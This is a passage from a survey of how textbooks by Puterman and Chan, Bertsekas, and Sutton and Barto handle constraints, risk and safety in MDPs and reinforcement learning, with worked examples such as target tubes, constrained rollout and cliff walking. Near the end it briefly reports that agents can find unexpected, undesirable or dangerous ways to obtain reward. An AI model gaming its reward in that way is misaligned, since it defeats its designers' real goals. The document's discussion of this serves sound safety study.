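An early paragraph of the draft also covers rewards with several components, such as a sword, a shield and a vial of potion in a fantasy game. Puterman and Chan give each item a numerical value and treat any two collections with the same total value as equally good. This is harmless for swords and potions, but applied to pay and breakages it is the penalty method with a fixed penalty per breakage, so it can miss the best policy under a limit on breakages.

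The same chapter defines randomised policies, although the authors say that the search for an optimal policy can leave them out under most optimality criteria. They include them because the linear programming formulation and some reinforcement learning algorithms rely on them. In Derman's book and in Section 8.9 of the 1994 book, the more basic reason was that a constraint may require them.

*Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (Puterman and Chan, 2026) has eleven chapters, listed on Puterman's page for the book. They begin with foundations and applications, then cover finite-horizon, discounted, total-reward, average-reward and partially observable models. The last three chapters, on approximation and simulation, contain the reinforcement learning. The appendices cover Markov chains and linear programming. No chapter or appendix title mentions constraints or risk, and neither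 does the publisher's list of topics. Derman's 1970 book did include constraints in a title. The 2026 chapters may still discuss constraints.

In the notes that accompany their drafts, Puterman and Chan say they want to give readers enough of a foundation to move on to current research, without covering all of the latest work on reinforcement learning. They left out continuous-time models because these did not seem to be a major research focus. That reason would not apply to constraints, which are the most common way to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning research. Constraints were more likely left out because the book has to teach two subjects and reinforcement learning took up the space. Puterman considers Chapters 2 to 5 sufficient for a course on MDPs. These chapters end with discounted models, two chapters before average reward, the topic under which he taught constraints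 in 1994.

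## Bertsekas's control texts, from the 1970s to the current course book

Puterman's constraints apply to averages, but control engineers more often face limits that must hold at every moment, such as keeping a tank from overflowing or an aircraft from stalling. Dimitri Bertsekas began with problems of this kind. His 1971 MIT doctoral thesis was about controlling a system when the designer knows only how large the disturbances can be. Halpern (2026) reports in *Professor Emeritus Dimitri Bertsekas, influential computer scientist and prolific author, dies* that he had written more than 20 books by the time he died at 83.

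Bertsekas based his main textbook, *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*, on over twenty years of teaching introductory graduate courses. An early edition had volumes of 400 and 304 pages, and both have grown since. In the fourth edition (Volume II in 2012, Volume I in 2017), no chapter or section title contains the word "constraint" or "risk". Linear programming, the usual tool for limits on expected cost, gets three pages for discounted problems and six for average-cost problems. Bertsekas does treat constraints and risk, but under other names and mostly in Volume I.

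*Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), his first book on learning methods, written with John Tsitsiklis, has less on constraints and risk. It has no chapter on either, and the nearest topic is a section on dynamic games. In one case study, on American football, the offence maximises its expected net score over a drive. The coach in Puterman and Chan's example, who gambles when behind, would need a different objective.

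### Removing forbidden actions

In Bertsekas's notation, x is the state, u is the control (his word for an action), and w is a random disturbance. The next state is x′ = f(x, u, w). He minimises a cost g where Sutton and Barto maximise a reward. If Jₖ(x) is the lowest expected cost from step k to the end, the ordinary recursion is

Jₖ(x) = min E[g(x, u, w) + Jₖ₊₁(x′)]

with the minimum over the controls u in a set Uₖ(x). This set contains the controls allowed in state x at step k. Bertsekas makes it part of the basic problem in Section 1.2, so a student works with limits on actions from the first chapter. One of his early examples is a warehouse that holds two units. With one unit in stock, the manager may order one more or none. The limit makes the calculation shorter, since the algorithm has fewer orders to compare.

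For a limit on a whole run, the designer also has to add whatever the limit depends on to the state. Bertsekas calls this state augmentation and covers it in seven pages of the same chapter. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot allows at most two breakages in ten trips, on every run. The state then has to include the number of breakages so far, and the short route is allowed only while that number is below two. The best policy is to take the short route until two things have broken. The robot makes about 9.15 short trips on average and earns about 96.6, compared with 100 without a limit and 60 if the owner allows no breakages at all. This policy is deterministic and, unlike the fair coin, keeps every robot within the limit.

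The chapter on shortest paths has a subsection on constrained and multiobjective problems in systems with no randomness. For example, a driver might want the quickest route whose total danger stays below a limit. The algorithm keeps several partial routes to the same place and discards one only if another is at least as good on every measure.

Forbidding actions state by state works only if the designer knows which ones to forbid. A control that looks harmless now can lead to a state where every control is dangerous. Bertsekas assumes in the basic problem that Uₖ(x) is never empty, so someone has to check beforehand that the system can't reach such a state. His early research provides a way to do this by planning for the worst case.

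### Planning for the worst case

Minimax control replaces the average over disturbances with the worst of them:

Jₖ(x) = min max [g(x, u, w) + Jₖ₊₁(x′)]

The maximum is over all disturbances that are possible given the current state and control. The designer needs a list or range of these disturbances, but not their probabilities. The calculation starts at the last step, as usual. For each state, the algorithm finds the worst outcome of each allowed control and picks the control whose worst outcome has the lowest cost, then moves back one step and repeats. Bertsekas covers this in Section 1.6 of the first volume, in four pages of main text.

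The robot earns at least 1 on a short trip and always earns 6 on a long one, so ten trips guarantee a total of 10 by the short route and 60 by the long route. The recursion allows the worst to happen on every trip, whatever happened before. If the owner knew that at most two of the ten short trips could go wrong, the short route would guarantee 8 × 11 + 2 × 1 = 90 and would be the better choice even for the most cautious owner. Using that knowledge in the recursion again requires adding the number of past breakages to the state. Much of the conservatism that people attribute to minimax methods comes from describing the possible disturbances too loosely.

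The second volume has a 14-page section on general forms of discounted dynamic programming, which extends the theory to dynamic games. The current course book has a section on minimax control near the end of the second of its three chapters, next to an application to computer chess. In chess, the "disturbance" is the opponent's move, and it is reasonable to assume the worst.

### Target tubes

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, asked when a controller can guarantee that the state stays inside a given region despite disturbances. The region may change from step to step, like the corridor an aircraft must follow as it descends. They called the sequence of regions a target tube.

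Let Xₖ be the permitted region at step k and N the last step. The recursion finds a smaller region Sₖ, from which the controller can guarantee to stay inside the tube until the end. At the last step the two are equal, so S_N = X_N. At each earlier step,

Sₖ = all x in Xₖ for which some allowed u puts f(x, u, w) in Sₖ₊₁ for every possible w

The order of "some" and "every" matters because the controller must choose u before w is known, so one control has to work against all disturbances. A controller can guarantee that the state stays in the tube if and only if the starting state is in S₀. This is minimax control with an unusual cost, 0 for each step inside the tube and 1 for each step outside. Sₖ is the set of states with a worst-case cost of 0.

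Take a system with a single number as its state:

x′ = x + u + w

The disturbance w can be anything between −1 and 1, and x must stay between −3 and 3. Suppose first that the control u can be up to 2 in size. To leave room for the disturbance, the controller must keep x + u between −2 and 2. From x = 3, a control of −1 is enough. Every state between −3 and 3 has a suitable control, so S is that whole interval at every step, and the controller can keep x inside it forever.

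Now suppose that u can be only up to 0.5 in size. With one step to go, x + u still has to end up between −2 and 2, but the control can move x by only 0.5. The controller can guarantee this only from states between −2.5 and 2.5. With two steps to go, x must next land in that smaller interval, so x + u has to be between −1.5 and 1.5, and the safe states are those between −2 and 2. The interval keeps losing 0.5 at each end:

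| Steps to go | Safe states |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 |
| 1 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 3 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 |
| 5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 6 | none |

Whatever the starting point, no controller can guarantee safety for six steps. The disturbance can move the state anywhere in a range of width 2, but the state would have to land in an interval of width 1. This rules out even the point 0, the only one left after subtracting another 0.5 at the sixth step. In this example, the controller can guarantee safety permanently exactly when its control is at least as strong as the largest disturbance.

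The system may not leave the interval soon, even though the set is empty. If w is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller always pushes towards 0, a system that starts at 0 leaves within six steps only if all six disturbances have the same sign, which has a probability of 1 in 32. An owner who would accept that risk should use a chance constraint, and one who wouldn't, or who has no probabilities to work with, should use the target tube.

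The recursion may also approach the set of safe states without reaching it in a finite number of steps. Suppose x′ = 2x + u, with no disturbance, controls up to 1 in size, and x again limited to between −3 and 3. The safe intervals now end at ±2, then ±1.5, ±1.25, ±1.125 and so on, and their limit is the interval from −1 to 1. A system that starts at 1.5 is inside the permitted region, but even under the strongest control it moves to 2, then 3, then 5. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (1972), Bertsekas studied when this limit is the set of states from which the system can be kept in the permitted region forever. He found that it may not be in general, but that it is under a compactness condition, which the small examples here meet because their intervals are bounded and include their endpoints.

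The sets become hard to compute in more than one dimension. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has a trillion points. For linear systems, Bertsekas and Rhodes therefore approximated the safe sets by ellipsoids. A computer can store these as matrices, and they lead to simple linear control laws. The approximation is conservative, so it can leave out some safe states.

The recursion also gives the designer the sets of allowed controls, which are given in the basic problem. In the first version of the example, only controls from −2 to −1 are allowed at x = 3, while all controls are allowed at x = 0. The designer can then minimise fuel, or any other expected cost, using only the allowed controls, without having to decide how much fuel a violation is worth.

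Bertsekas added a section on "set membership" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty with bounds but no probabilities, to his main textbook only in 2000, 29 years after his paper with Rhodes. The publisher's description of that expanded edition of the first volume, reproduced by AbeBooks, lists the section among the additions. In the fourth edition the material is in Section 3.6, whose eleven pages of main text cover both estimating the state and controlling it. The section comes after inventory control, portfolios, optimal stopping and scheduling, so a teacher short of time might well skip it.

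### Risk in a portfolio, an appendix and an exercise

Bertsekas's treatment of risk is more scattered. The longest passage on it in the main text of the first volume is a six-page section on dynamic portfolio analysis. An investor divides wealth between assets at each step and maximises the expected utility of final wealth. Current wealth is already the state, so the ordinary recursion works unchanged, and the utility function applies only at the last step. Bertsekas works out the best investments for a family of utility functions that includes the exponential, the logarithm and powers.

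The same publisher's description lists a new appendix on the minimax and expected utility approaches. It is the last of six appendices in the fourth edition. It mostly covers choosing an objective before any calculation starts, so a reader who goes straight to the algorithms is unlikely to see it.

Exponential cost, the risk measure best suited to dynamic programming, appears in the first volume as an exercise at the end of Chapter 1. The controller minimises the expected value of exp(β × total cost), where a positive β makes it cautious. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the current step's factor can be separated from the rest:

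Jₖ(x) = min E[exp(βg(x, u, w)) Jₖ₊₁(x′)]

The recursion starts from J = 1 if there is no cost at the end. The only change from the ordinary recursion is that the step's cost now multiplies the future value, through its exponential, where before it was added. If g doesn't depend on w, taking logarithms of J and dividing by β gives a version that looks more familiar:

Vₖ(x) = min [g(x, u) + (1/β) ln E exp(βVₖ₊₁(x′))]

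Here the certainty equivalent of the future cost has replaced its expectation.

Suppose the robot that loses a paid step in the workshop after each breakage has two steps left, and β = 0.4. Cost is minus pay, so a lower J is better. On the last trip, the short route scores 0.9 × e^(−4.4) + 0.1 × e^(−0.4), or about 0.078, and the long route scores e^(−2.4), or about 0.091, so the robot takes the short route. One step earlier, a successful short trip leads to a state with J = 0.078, but a breakage leads to the workshop, where J = 1. The short route now scores about 0.068 and the long route about 0.007. The robot therefore takes the long route first and the short route second, for an expected pay of 16. A risk-neutral robot would take the short route both times, for an expected pay of 19.

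Students who skip the exercise miss all of this, though Bertsekas puts more into his exercises than most textbook authors do. In the solutions to *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2008) calls them "a significant extension of the scope and coverage of the book". He published them free of charge, with answers to the theoretical exercises he had marked.

Minimax and exponential cost have a more central place in his research monographs. In 1978 Bertsekas and Steven Shreve had already treated both as special cases of one abstract model in *Stochastic Optimal Control*. Bertsekas (2018), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, developed the idea further. He writes the quantity inside the minimum as H(x, u, J), a function of the state, the control and the estimate of future cost. Three choices of H give three kinds of controller, where α is the discount factor:

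- expected cost: E[g + αJ(x′)]
- worst case: max [g + αJ(x′)]
- exponential cost: E[exp(βg) J(x′)]

All three are monotone, meaning that a higher estimate of future cost never lowers H. Many results about dynamic programming need only this property and some form of convergence. With bounded costs and α below 1, convergence is easy to prove for the first two. If two estimates of J differ by at most 1 in every state, they differ by at most α after one application of the recursion, so repeated application shrinks the difference toward zero.

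Exponential cost lacks this protection. Consider a machine that costs 1 per step until an engineer repairs it, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. The expected cost is 10. With β = 0.1 the certainty equivalent is about 30, and once β reaches about 0.105 it is infinite, because the exponential cost of a long delay grows faster than its probability shrinks. A designer who raises β slightly to be more cautious can therefore end up with no finite answer. Bertsekas handles such problems in the main text of the monograph, in a chapter on models where some policies are well behaved and others aren't. The mathematics is too demanding for most first courses, which helps to explain why the same criterion is only an exercise in the textbook.

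### Constrained rollout

Bertsekas began a series of books on reinforcement learning in 2019. On his website for *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, he describes their subject as problems too large to solve exactly, and says that no method is "guaranteed to work for all or even most problems". The current edition of his course textbook, *A Course in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has about 500 pages in three chapters. The second chapter includes a section called "Constrained Forms of Rollout Algorithms", which he taught with two other topics in the sixth of twelve lectures in the 2025 course.

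Rollout improves on an existing rule of thumb, the base heuristic. At each step, the algorithm simulates every possible next move, using the heuristic to complete each run, and makes the move whose completed run is best. The constrained version, which Bertsekas proposed in a 2005 report, discards every move whose completed run breaks a constraint and picks the best remaining move.

Suppose the robot has to make four trips on a battery with 6 units of charge. A fast trip uses 2 units and earns 10, and a slow trip uses 1 unit and earns 6. The base heuristic is to make only slow trips, which uses 4 units and earns 24.

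1. Before the first trip, the robot compares a slow trip with a fast one, each followed by three slow trips. The fast start uses 5 units and earns 28, so the robot takes it.
2. Before the second trip, another fast trip followed by two slow ones would bring the total to 6 units and 32 in pay. The robot takes it.
3. Before the third trip, another fast trip followed by a slow one would bring the total to 7 units. The robot discards it and goes slowly.
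4. The same happens on the fourth trip. The robot finishes with an empty battery and 32 in pay.

This is the best possible result in this example, but rollout doesn't always find the best one. If a fast fourth trip earned 20, the robot could earn 42 by saving charge for it. Rollout with the same heuristic would still use the spare charge on the first two trips and earn 32. That plan would stay within the battery's capacity and beat the heuristic, which is all that rollout guarantees.

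Even that guarantee needs two conditions. The heuristic must be able to complete the run within the constraints from the starting state, and it must be sequentially consistent, meaning that it continues the same plan if restarted partway through. To see why these are enough, suppose the last completed run met the constraints. After the robot makes the first move of that run, the heuristic would continue as before, so the next move in the old plan again leads to a run that meets the constraints. At least one move therefore always passes the filter, and its reward is no worse than that of the old plan. Bertsekas also gives a weaker condition, sequential improvement, that serves the same purpose.

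Either condition can fail. A heuristic that plans only fast trips needs 8 units for all four. A slow first trip followed by three fast ones still needs 7, so the robot has no acceptable first move, even though four slow trips would have met the constraint. An inconsistent heuristic can fail later. Suppose it plans two fast trips when exactly two remain, and only slow trips otherwise. The robot makes a fast first trip because the heuristic then plans three slow ones. Before the second trip, both options lead to two fast trips and a total of 7 or 8 units, so the filter rejects both.

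The remedy, which Bertsekas calls fortified rollout, is to store the best complete plan found so far and follow it unless the algorithm finds a better one that also meets the constraints. The robot falls back on its stored plan and makes a slow second trip. Before the third trip, it finds that a fast trip followed by a slow one would use exactly 6 units. It again ends with 32. Fortified rollout needs only an initial plan that meets the constraints.

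Model predictive control, the method that process engineers use most for problems with limits, is closely related. The controller plans a fixed number of steps that stay in the permitted region and end at a chosen resting point, carries out the first control, and plans again. The rest of the old plan, followed by a step at the resting point, is always an acceptable new plan, so the difficulty is in finding the initial plan. In the example x′ = 2x + u, no plan from 1.5 reaches 0 without leaving the permitted region. From 0.9, the state can go to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0.

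Bertsekas's 2019 book has seven pages on model predictive control, followed by three on target tubes and what he calls the constrained controllability condition. The condition requires that the controller can bring every permitted state to the resting point within a fixed number of steps without breaking a limit. If the condition fails, the designer has to shrink the permitted region, and the tube recursion shows by how much. The section containing these three pages does not involve learning.

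### When the model has to be learned

Apart from the list of allowed actions, all of these methods require a model, which a reinforcement learning agent often lacks at the start. Minimax control and target tubes need the function f and bounds on the disturbance, exponential cost needs f and the disturbance probabilities, and constrained rollout needs a simulator that predicts the run correctly.

The list of allowed controls carries over best to learning by trial and error. An agent can restrict both its exploration and its final policy to that list, so the limit holds from the first step. But someone has to know the list in advance, which is harder for an unfamiliar machine than for one with a known rule such as "never open both valves".

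Bounds on disturbances are hard to learn from data. Suppose a designer has recorded 1,000 independent disturbances, none larger than 1. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of a larger one could still be as high as 0.3% per step. At that rate, the probability of at least one larger disturbance in the next 1,000 steps is 95%. The guarantee for the target tube assumes that disturbances stay within the bound, so it would probably not apply over all those steps, even though every recorded disturbance was within the bound.

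The designer can leave a margin for disturbances larger than the assumed bound. In the first tube example, a controller that saves fuel might do nothing at x = 2, since a disturbance of 1 takes the state only to 3. If the true bound is 1.2, the state can reach 3.2, which is outside the interval. A controller that always pushes towards 0 as hard as needed, up to its full strength of 2, would keep the state inside the interval even with disturbances of up to 2. Both controllers have the same safe set under the assumed bound, so the recursion alone gives no reason to prefer the second.

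Exponential cost has a related problem, because a more cautious criterion depends more on events that the agent has rarely seen. With β = 0.5, breakages occur on a tenth of short trips but contribute about 94% of the expected exponential. About one robot in eight would see no breakage in its first twenty short trips. It would then estimate the route's certainty equivalent at 11 instead of about 5.5, and would choose the short route for the wrong reason.

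Bertsekas handles an unknown model with adaptive control, in which the controller estimates the missing quantities while it runs. The first volume of the main textbook has eight pages on it, and the course book has a section on adaptive control by rollout, where the algorithm repeats its simulations with the new model when the estimates change. In the battery example, suppose a fast trip really uses 3 units. If the robot measures its charge after the first trip, it has 3 units left, just enough for three slow trips. If it measures only after two fast trips, the battery is empty and the robot is stranded. In both cases, the filter in constrained rollout worked correctly but used a wrong number for the charge.

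Control theorists have long known that a controller still learning about its system has two reasons to act differently from one that has full knowledge of it. It may act less aggressively because the effects of its actions are uncertain, which they call caution, or it may disturb the system on purpose to learn more, which they call probing. In the standard theory, the controller balances the two by minimising expected cost, so it will probe whenever the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected damage. Safe exploration would require a separate limit on that damage, which minimising expected cost alone doesn't provide.

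## Sutton and Barto's two editions, 1998 and 2018

Most of Bertsekas's methods need a model before the controller starts running. Sutton and Barto write mainly about agents that have no model and learn from the results of their own actions, so their readers have more reason to worry about harm during learning. Their second edition has 480 pages before the references, but no chapter or section title contains the word "constraint", "risk" or "safety", and the index has no entry for constraints or risk. The index entry for safety lists page 434 and pages 476 to 478, all after page 256, where the ten chapters they recommend for a one-semester course end.

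A student on that course still encounters two ideas that matter for safety. Chapter 3 introduces the reward hypothesis, and Chapter 6 gives an example in which one algorithm learns to stay away from a cliff while another learns to walk along its edge.

### The reward hypothesis

In Section 3.2, Sutton and Barto state the reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, over time. An agent built on it is therefore risk-neutral, and its designer has to put pay and breakages on the same scale. Sutton and Barto credit the hypothesis to a personal communication from the computer scientist Michael Littman. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) quote the same wording and attribute it to a 2004 note by Sutton and a 2017 lecture by Littman.

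Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis with examples but do not prove it. Researchers have rewarded walking robots for forward motion and given robots in mazes −1 for every step before they escape. For a robot that collects empty drinks cans, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 per can and perhaps negative rewards when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. A robot arm could get +1 for each object it puts in place and a small negative reward for jerky movement. These negative rewards are examples of the penalty method, although Sutton and Barto do not use the term or explain how to choose the size of a penalty.

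The size of the penalty can matter a great deal, as Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot shows. The robot's battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or, when its battery is low, go home to recharge. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. Sutton and Barto leave most of the other quantities as symbols. Suppose that a search finds two cans on average, waiting brings in one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose also that a search leaves a high battery low with probability 0.2 and runs a low battery flat with probability 0.1.

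Solving the Bellman equations for these numbers gives a value of 16.2 for searching when the battery is low and 15.8 for recharging. The robot therefore keeps searching and, in the long run, needs a rescue about once every 15 steps. If the penalty is more than about 4.3, it always recharges and never needs a rescue. As with the delivery robot, no penalty makes a rescue rate between these two the only optimal one.

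Sutton and Barto also advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should get a reward for winning but not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. They suggest putting knowledge about good methods into the initial policy or the initial value estimates. This is sound advice for goals, but many safety requirements are about how the agent reaches its goal, such as a rule that the robot must not enter a laboratory while looking for cans. An initial policy that avoids the laboratory would not enforce the rule, because the agent could learn to go in later.

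In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto write that their framework may not represent every decision problem usefully, and in Exercise 3.2 they ask the reader to look for clear exceptions. A teacher could use this exercise to introduce constraints. Researchers have since tested the reward hypothesis formally.

Chapter 3 also describes how reinforcement learning puts most of its effort into states the agent meets often and less into rare ones. Sutton and Barto present this as an advantage, but it is a problem for safety. Their example is a backgammon program that plays exceptionally well even though it might make very bad decisions in positions that never come up against experts. A mistake that happens once in a million steps hardly affects the average reward if it reduces reward by 1, but it lowers the average by 1 per step if it reduces reward by a million. An agent may train for a long time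 without meeting the state where such a mistake happens.

### Cliff walking

The cliff example compares two algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are the cliff. Each move takes the agent one cell up, down, left or right and has a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting. The shortest path, up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, takes 13 steps, while a detour along the top row takes 17.

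Both algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the return after taking action a in state s. On 90% of steps the agent takes the action with the highest value, and on the other 10% it picks one of the four actions at random. Any particular wrong move therefore has a probability of 0.1/4, or 1 in 40. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, the agent shifts Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

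- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next
- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, b), with the maximum over all actions b

Take a cell on the edge of the cliff that is five steps from the goal, and suppose for simplicity that the table contains the correct values for an agent that makes no random moves. Moving right is worth −5. Moving up or left is worth −7, because it adds two steps. Moving down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for walking the whole path again. Q-learning uses the maximum, so it values the cell at −5. Sarsa uses the next action, which is right with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. On average it values the cell at

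0.925 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−113) = −7.8

Each cell along the edge therefore lowers Sarsa's estimated return by about 2.8 more than it lowers Q-learning's. Over ten cells, this difference is far larger than the penalty for the detour's four extra steps, so Sarsa learns to take the detour.

Q-learning finds the better path, along the cliff edge, but gets a lower return while it explores. This path passes through eleven cells next to the cliff, including the start. If we ignore random moves that do not lead into the cliff, the agent gets past all eleven with probability 0.975¹¹, or about 76%. Each fall gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start, so the average return is about −47. On the detour, only the starting cell is next to the cliff, and the average return is about −20. Sutton and Barto's learning curves for 500 episodes show the same order.

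They add that both algorithms would converge to the edge path if the exploration rate fell gradually to zero. By a rough calculation, even for an agent that allows for its own random moves, the detour along the top row is worth its four extra steps only while the exploration rate is above about 1.5%. A path through the middle row takes two extra steps and is worth taking down to about 0.75%. If the penalty for a fall were 1,000 instead of 100, the top row would remain better than the edge down to about 0.16%. However large the penalty, the edge eventually becomes the better path as the exploration rate approaches zero, because an agent that makes no random moves never falls from it.

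Sarsa's detour is therefore a way of maximising average return while the agent sometimes moves at random. It isn't a safety constraint, which would limit the number of falls and still apply after exploration ended. Even during exploration, the detour doesn't guarantee that such a limit would be met. The cliff is immediately to the right of the start, so about one attempt in 40 begins with a fall. Raising the penalty would not prevent these falls, because the agent makes these moves at random, regardless of their value.

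Q-learning leaves out the danger from the agent's own random moves, but it does account for danger from the environment. If a wind blew the agent down one cell on 2.5% of steps, whatever action it chose, the wind would affect the next state and so would be part of Q-learning's target. Both algorithms would then keep away from the edge, even without exploration.

A third algorithm, Expected Sarsa, makes this difference easy to see. It replaces Q(s′, a′) with the average over all possible next actions. If the average includes the random moves, the cell above gets −7.8 every time, without the noise Sarsa gets from using one action at a time. If it includes only the best action, Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning. Sutton and Barto test the algorithms on the cliff for 100 episodes, averaged across 50,000 runs, and for 100,000 episodes, averaged across 10 runs. Expected Sarsa keeps Sarsa's advantage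 over Q-learning and works well with a much wider range of step sizes.

None of the three algorithms avoids harm while it learns where the cliff is. If all values start at 0, untried actions look better than tried ones, because every reward in this problem is negative. The agent will then step off the cliff at least once from each edge cell that it visits often enough, and there are eleven moves that lead off the cliff.

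A designer who knew where the cliff was could remove these eleven moves from the list of allowed actions, as Bertsekas does in his basic problem. The agent could then explore without falling, and Q-learning's path along the edge would be safe. Sutton and Barto do not suggest this for the cliff, which they use to explain the difference between learning about the policy the agent follows, as Sarsa does, and learning about the best policy, as Q-learning does.

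Sutton and Barto's standard way of judging exploration doesn't measure harm either. In the notes to Chapter 2, they describe a measure that counts the steps on which an agent fails to choose a nearly optimal action, so a move off the cliff counts the same as one needless step to the left.

### Safety methods in the case studies

Three of the applications in Chapter 16 use methods that a specialist in safe reinforcement learning would recognise. Sutton and Barto mention the safety benefits in passing but don't present the methods as general tools.

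The first is a betting strategy for Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. On certain squares, a contestant has to choose a bet before seeing the clue. Gerald Tesauro and his colleagues at IBM trained a neural network to estimate Watson's chance of winning the game from any position, using millions of simulated games against models of human players. If p is the chance of a correct answer and S is Watson's current score, the value of a bet is

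p × v(S + bet) + (1 − p) × v(S − bet)

where v is the estimated chance of winning the game from the new position. Choosing the bet with the highest value led to what the IBM team called "a frightening amount of risk". They made two changes. They subtracted a small fraction of the standard deviation of the two outcomes, and they prohibited any bet that would take v below a certain limit after a wrong answer.

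Suppose Watson has a 75% chance of answering correctly. With a small bet, its chance of winning the game would be 72% after a correct answer and 68% after a wrong one, for an average of 71%. With a large bet, the figures would be 85% and 35%, for an average of 72.5%, so a risk-neutral Watson would make the large bet. The standard deviations are about 1.7 percentage points for the small bet and 21.7 for the large one. If Watson subtracted a tenth of the standard deviation from each average, the results would be 70.8 and 70.3, and it would make the small bet instead. Requiring at least a 40% chance of winning after a wrong answer would also rule out the large bet, whatever its average.

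According to Sutton and Barto, the changes slightly reduced Watson's expected chance of winning and greatly reduced the risk, especially where it would otherwise have bet most or all of its money. The risk adjustment was probably useful as protection against errors in Watson's estimates. The estimate p came from its record on old questions and v from simulated opponents, and an error in either does more damage when the bet is large. If both estimates were exact, there would be no reason to give up any chance of winning.

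The betting strategy as a whole raised Watson's win rate in simulation from 61% to 67%, although a typical game included only one or two of these bets. Sutton and Barto don't give the size of the fraction or the limit. They also don't point out that the adjustment combines a penalty on spread with a hard limit on one estimated outcome, or connect it to the literature on risk measures.

The second case is a controller for computer memory, which İpek and three colleagues described in 2008. The controller decides the order in which to open rows of memory cells, read from them and write to them. The hardware requires certain delays between commands, and breaking these rules could endanger the system. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each read or write command and 0 for anything else. It learns with Sarsa and explores on 5% of steps.

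İpek and colleagues let the agent choose only among commands that were legal at that moment. The restriction applied to random exploration as well as to learned behaviour, so it was a hard constraint from the first step. When no other command was legal, the controller issued one that does nothing, so the list of allowed controls was never empty, as Bertsekas requires.

Sutton and Barto explain the method in terms of A(s), the set of actions available in state s. This set is part of their definition of an MDP on page 48, but they do not describe it as a way to protect a system until page 434. The agent learns in a part of the state space that they call a "safe" region (the quotation marks are theirs). They also point out that the legal commands and the agent's value estimates depended on different information. A designer can therefore give the filter a precise rule even if the agent learns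 from a simplified description of the state.

In simulation, the agent beat the best conventional controller by 7% to 33% on nine workloads, averaging 19%. A version that kept learning while in use did 8% better than one that İpek and colleagues trained in advance and then froze. Letting the agent explore during operation was therefore worthwhile for this task, and the filter made it acceptable. The tests were simulated because building the chip would have been too expensive.

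In the third case, the danger was that a new policy might be worse than the old one. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, working at the software company Adobe, wanted to choose advertisements that would get more clicks over a customer's repeated visits. They first tested new policies on records of how customers had responded to randomly chosen offers. The basic tool for this is importance sampling, which Sutton and Barto teach in Chapter 5. It multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded choices under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one.

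This can require a lot of data. One bank in the study had chosen among seven offers at random. For a customer with five visits, a policy with one fixed choice per visit would match the recorded offers in only one of 7⁵ = 16,807 cases on average. Each matching record would receive a weight of 16,807, so a few customers could determine the whole estimate. Theocharous and colleagues therefore used a method that also calculates how confident the tester can be that the new policy is an improvement. Relying on these guarantees, Adobe announced in 2016 that it would include the new algorithm in its marketing software.

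Sutton and Barto leave out the details of the confidence method and refer readers to Philip Thomas's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Here "safe" means that a new policy is unlikely to perform worse than the current one. Unlike Sarsa's detour or a penalty, this method allows a new policy to be tested before it affects any customer. But the test needs records from a policy that already tries the relevant actions, so in the cliff example the records would have to include falls.

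### Reward design and safety in Chapter 17

Sutton and Barto's direct discussion of safety is in the last chapter, "Frontiers". In Section 17.4, on designing rewards, they write that designers often find a reward by trial and error, adjusting it if they don't like what the agent learns. Agents can also find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them undesirable or even dangerous. Sutton and Barto describe this as a long-standing problem for every method based on optimisation.

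Adding a small constant to every reward can reverse the task. If the designer of the cliff problem added 2 to every reward, the reward for each ordinary step would be +1, and the agent would do best by never reaching the goal. Exercise 3.16 covers this kind of change. In a problem that never ends, adding a constant doesn't change the best policy, so a designer who has worked only on such problems might not expect this effect.

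Section 17.4 also deals with agents that rarely receive any reward and so learn slowly. Extra rewards for reaching subgoals may lead the agent away from the real goal, and Sutton and Barto prefer to give the agent an initial guess v₀(s) at the value of each state. The agent then learns a correction to this guess:

v(s) = v₀(s) + learned correction

The initial guess affects early behaviour without changing what the agent is trying to maximise. Sutton and Barto propose it to speed up learning, but it could also reduce harm. If the agent in the cliff example started with a value of −113 for each of the eleven dangerous moves, it would make them only at random, which would prevent many early falls. The guess would not be a constraint, because the random moves would continue and experience could correct a guess that was too pessimistic.

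Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward from an expert's behaviour when the designer can't write one down. Sutton and Barto warn that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward that is equal for all states and actions fits any behaviour. The same problem affects safety limits. A driver who never leaves the road may be avoiding danger or may have no reason to leave it, and a learner can't tell which from the driving alone.

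Designers can also search automatically for a reward that leads to good results by their own standard. Experiments by Barto and others found that the best reward sometimes differs from the designer's goal, because the agent has limited time, information or computing power. Sutton and Barto compare this to evolution, which gave animals a taste for certain foods because they cannot measure nutritional value directly. They add that such a taste can be harmful in a new environment. A reward that substitutes for the real goal may likewise stop working when conditions change.

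Section 17.5 lists six problems for future research. The last is how to make it "acceptably safe" to put reinforcement learning agents into physical environments, which Sutton and Barto call one of the most pressing. They return to it in Section 17.6, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence", which ends the book.

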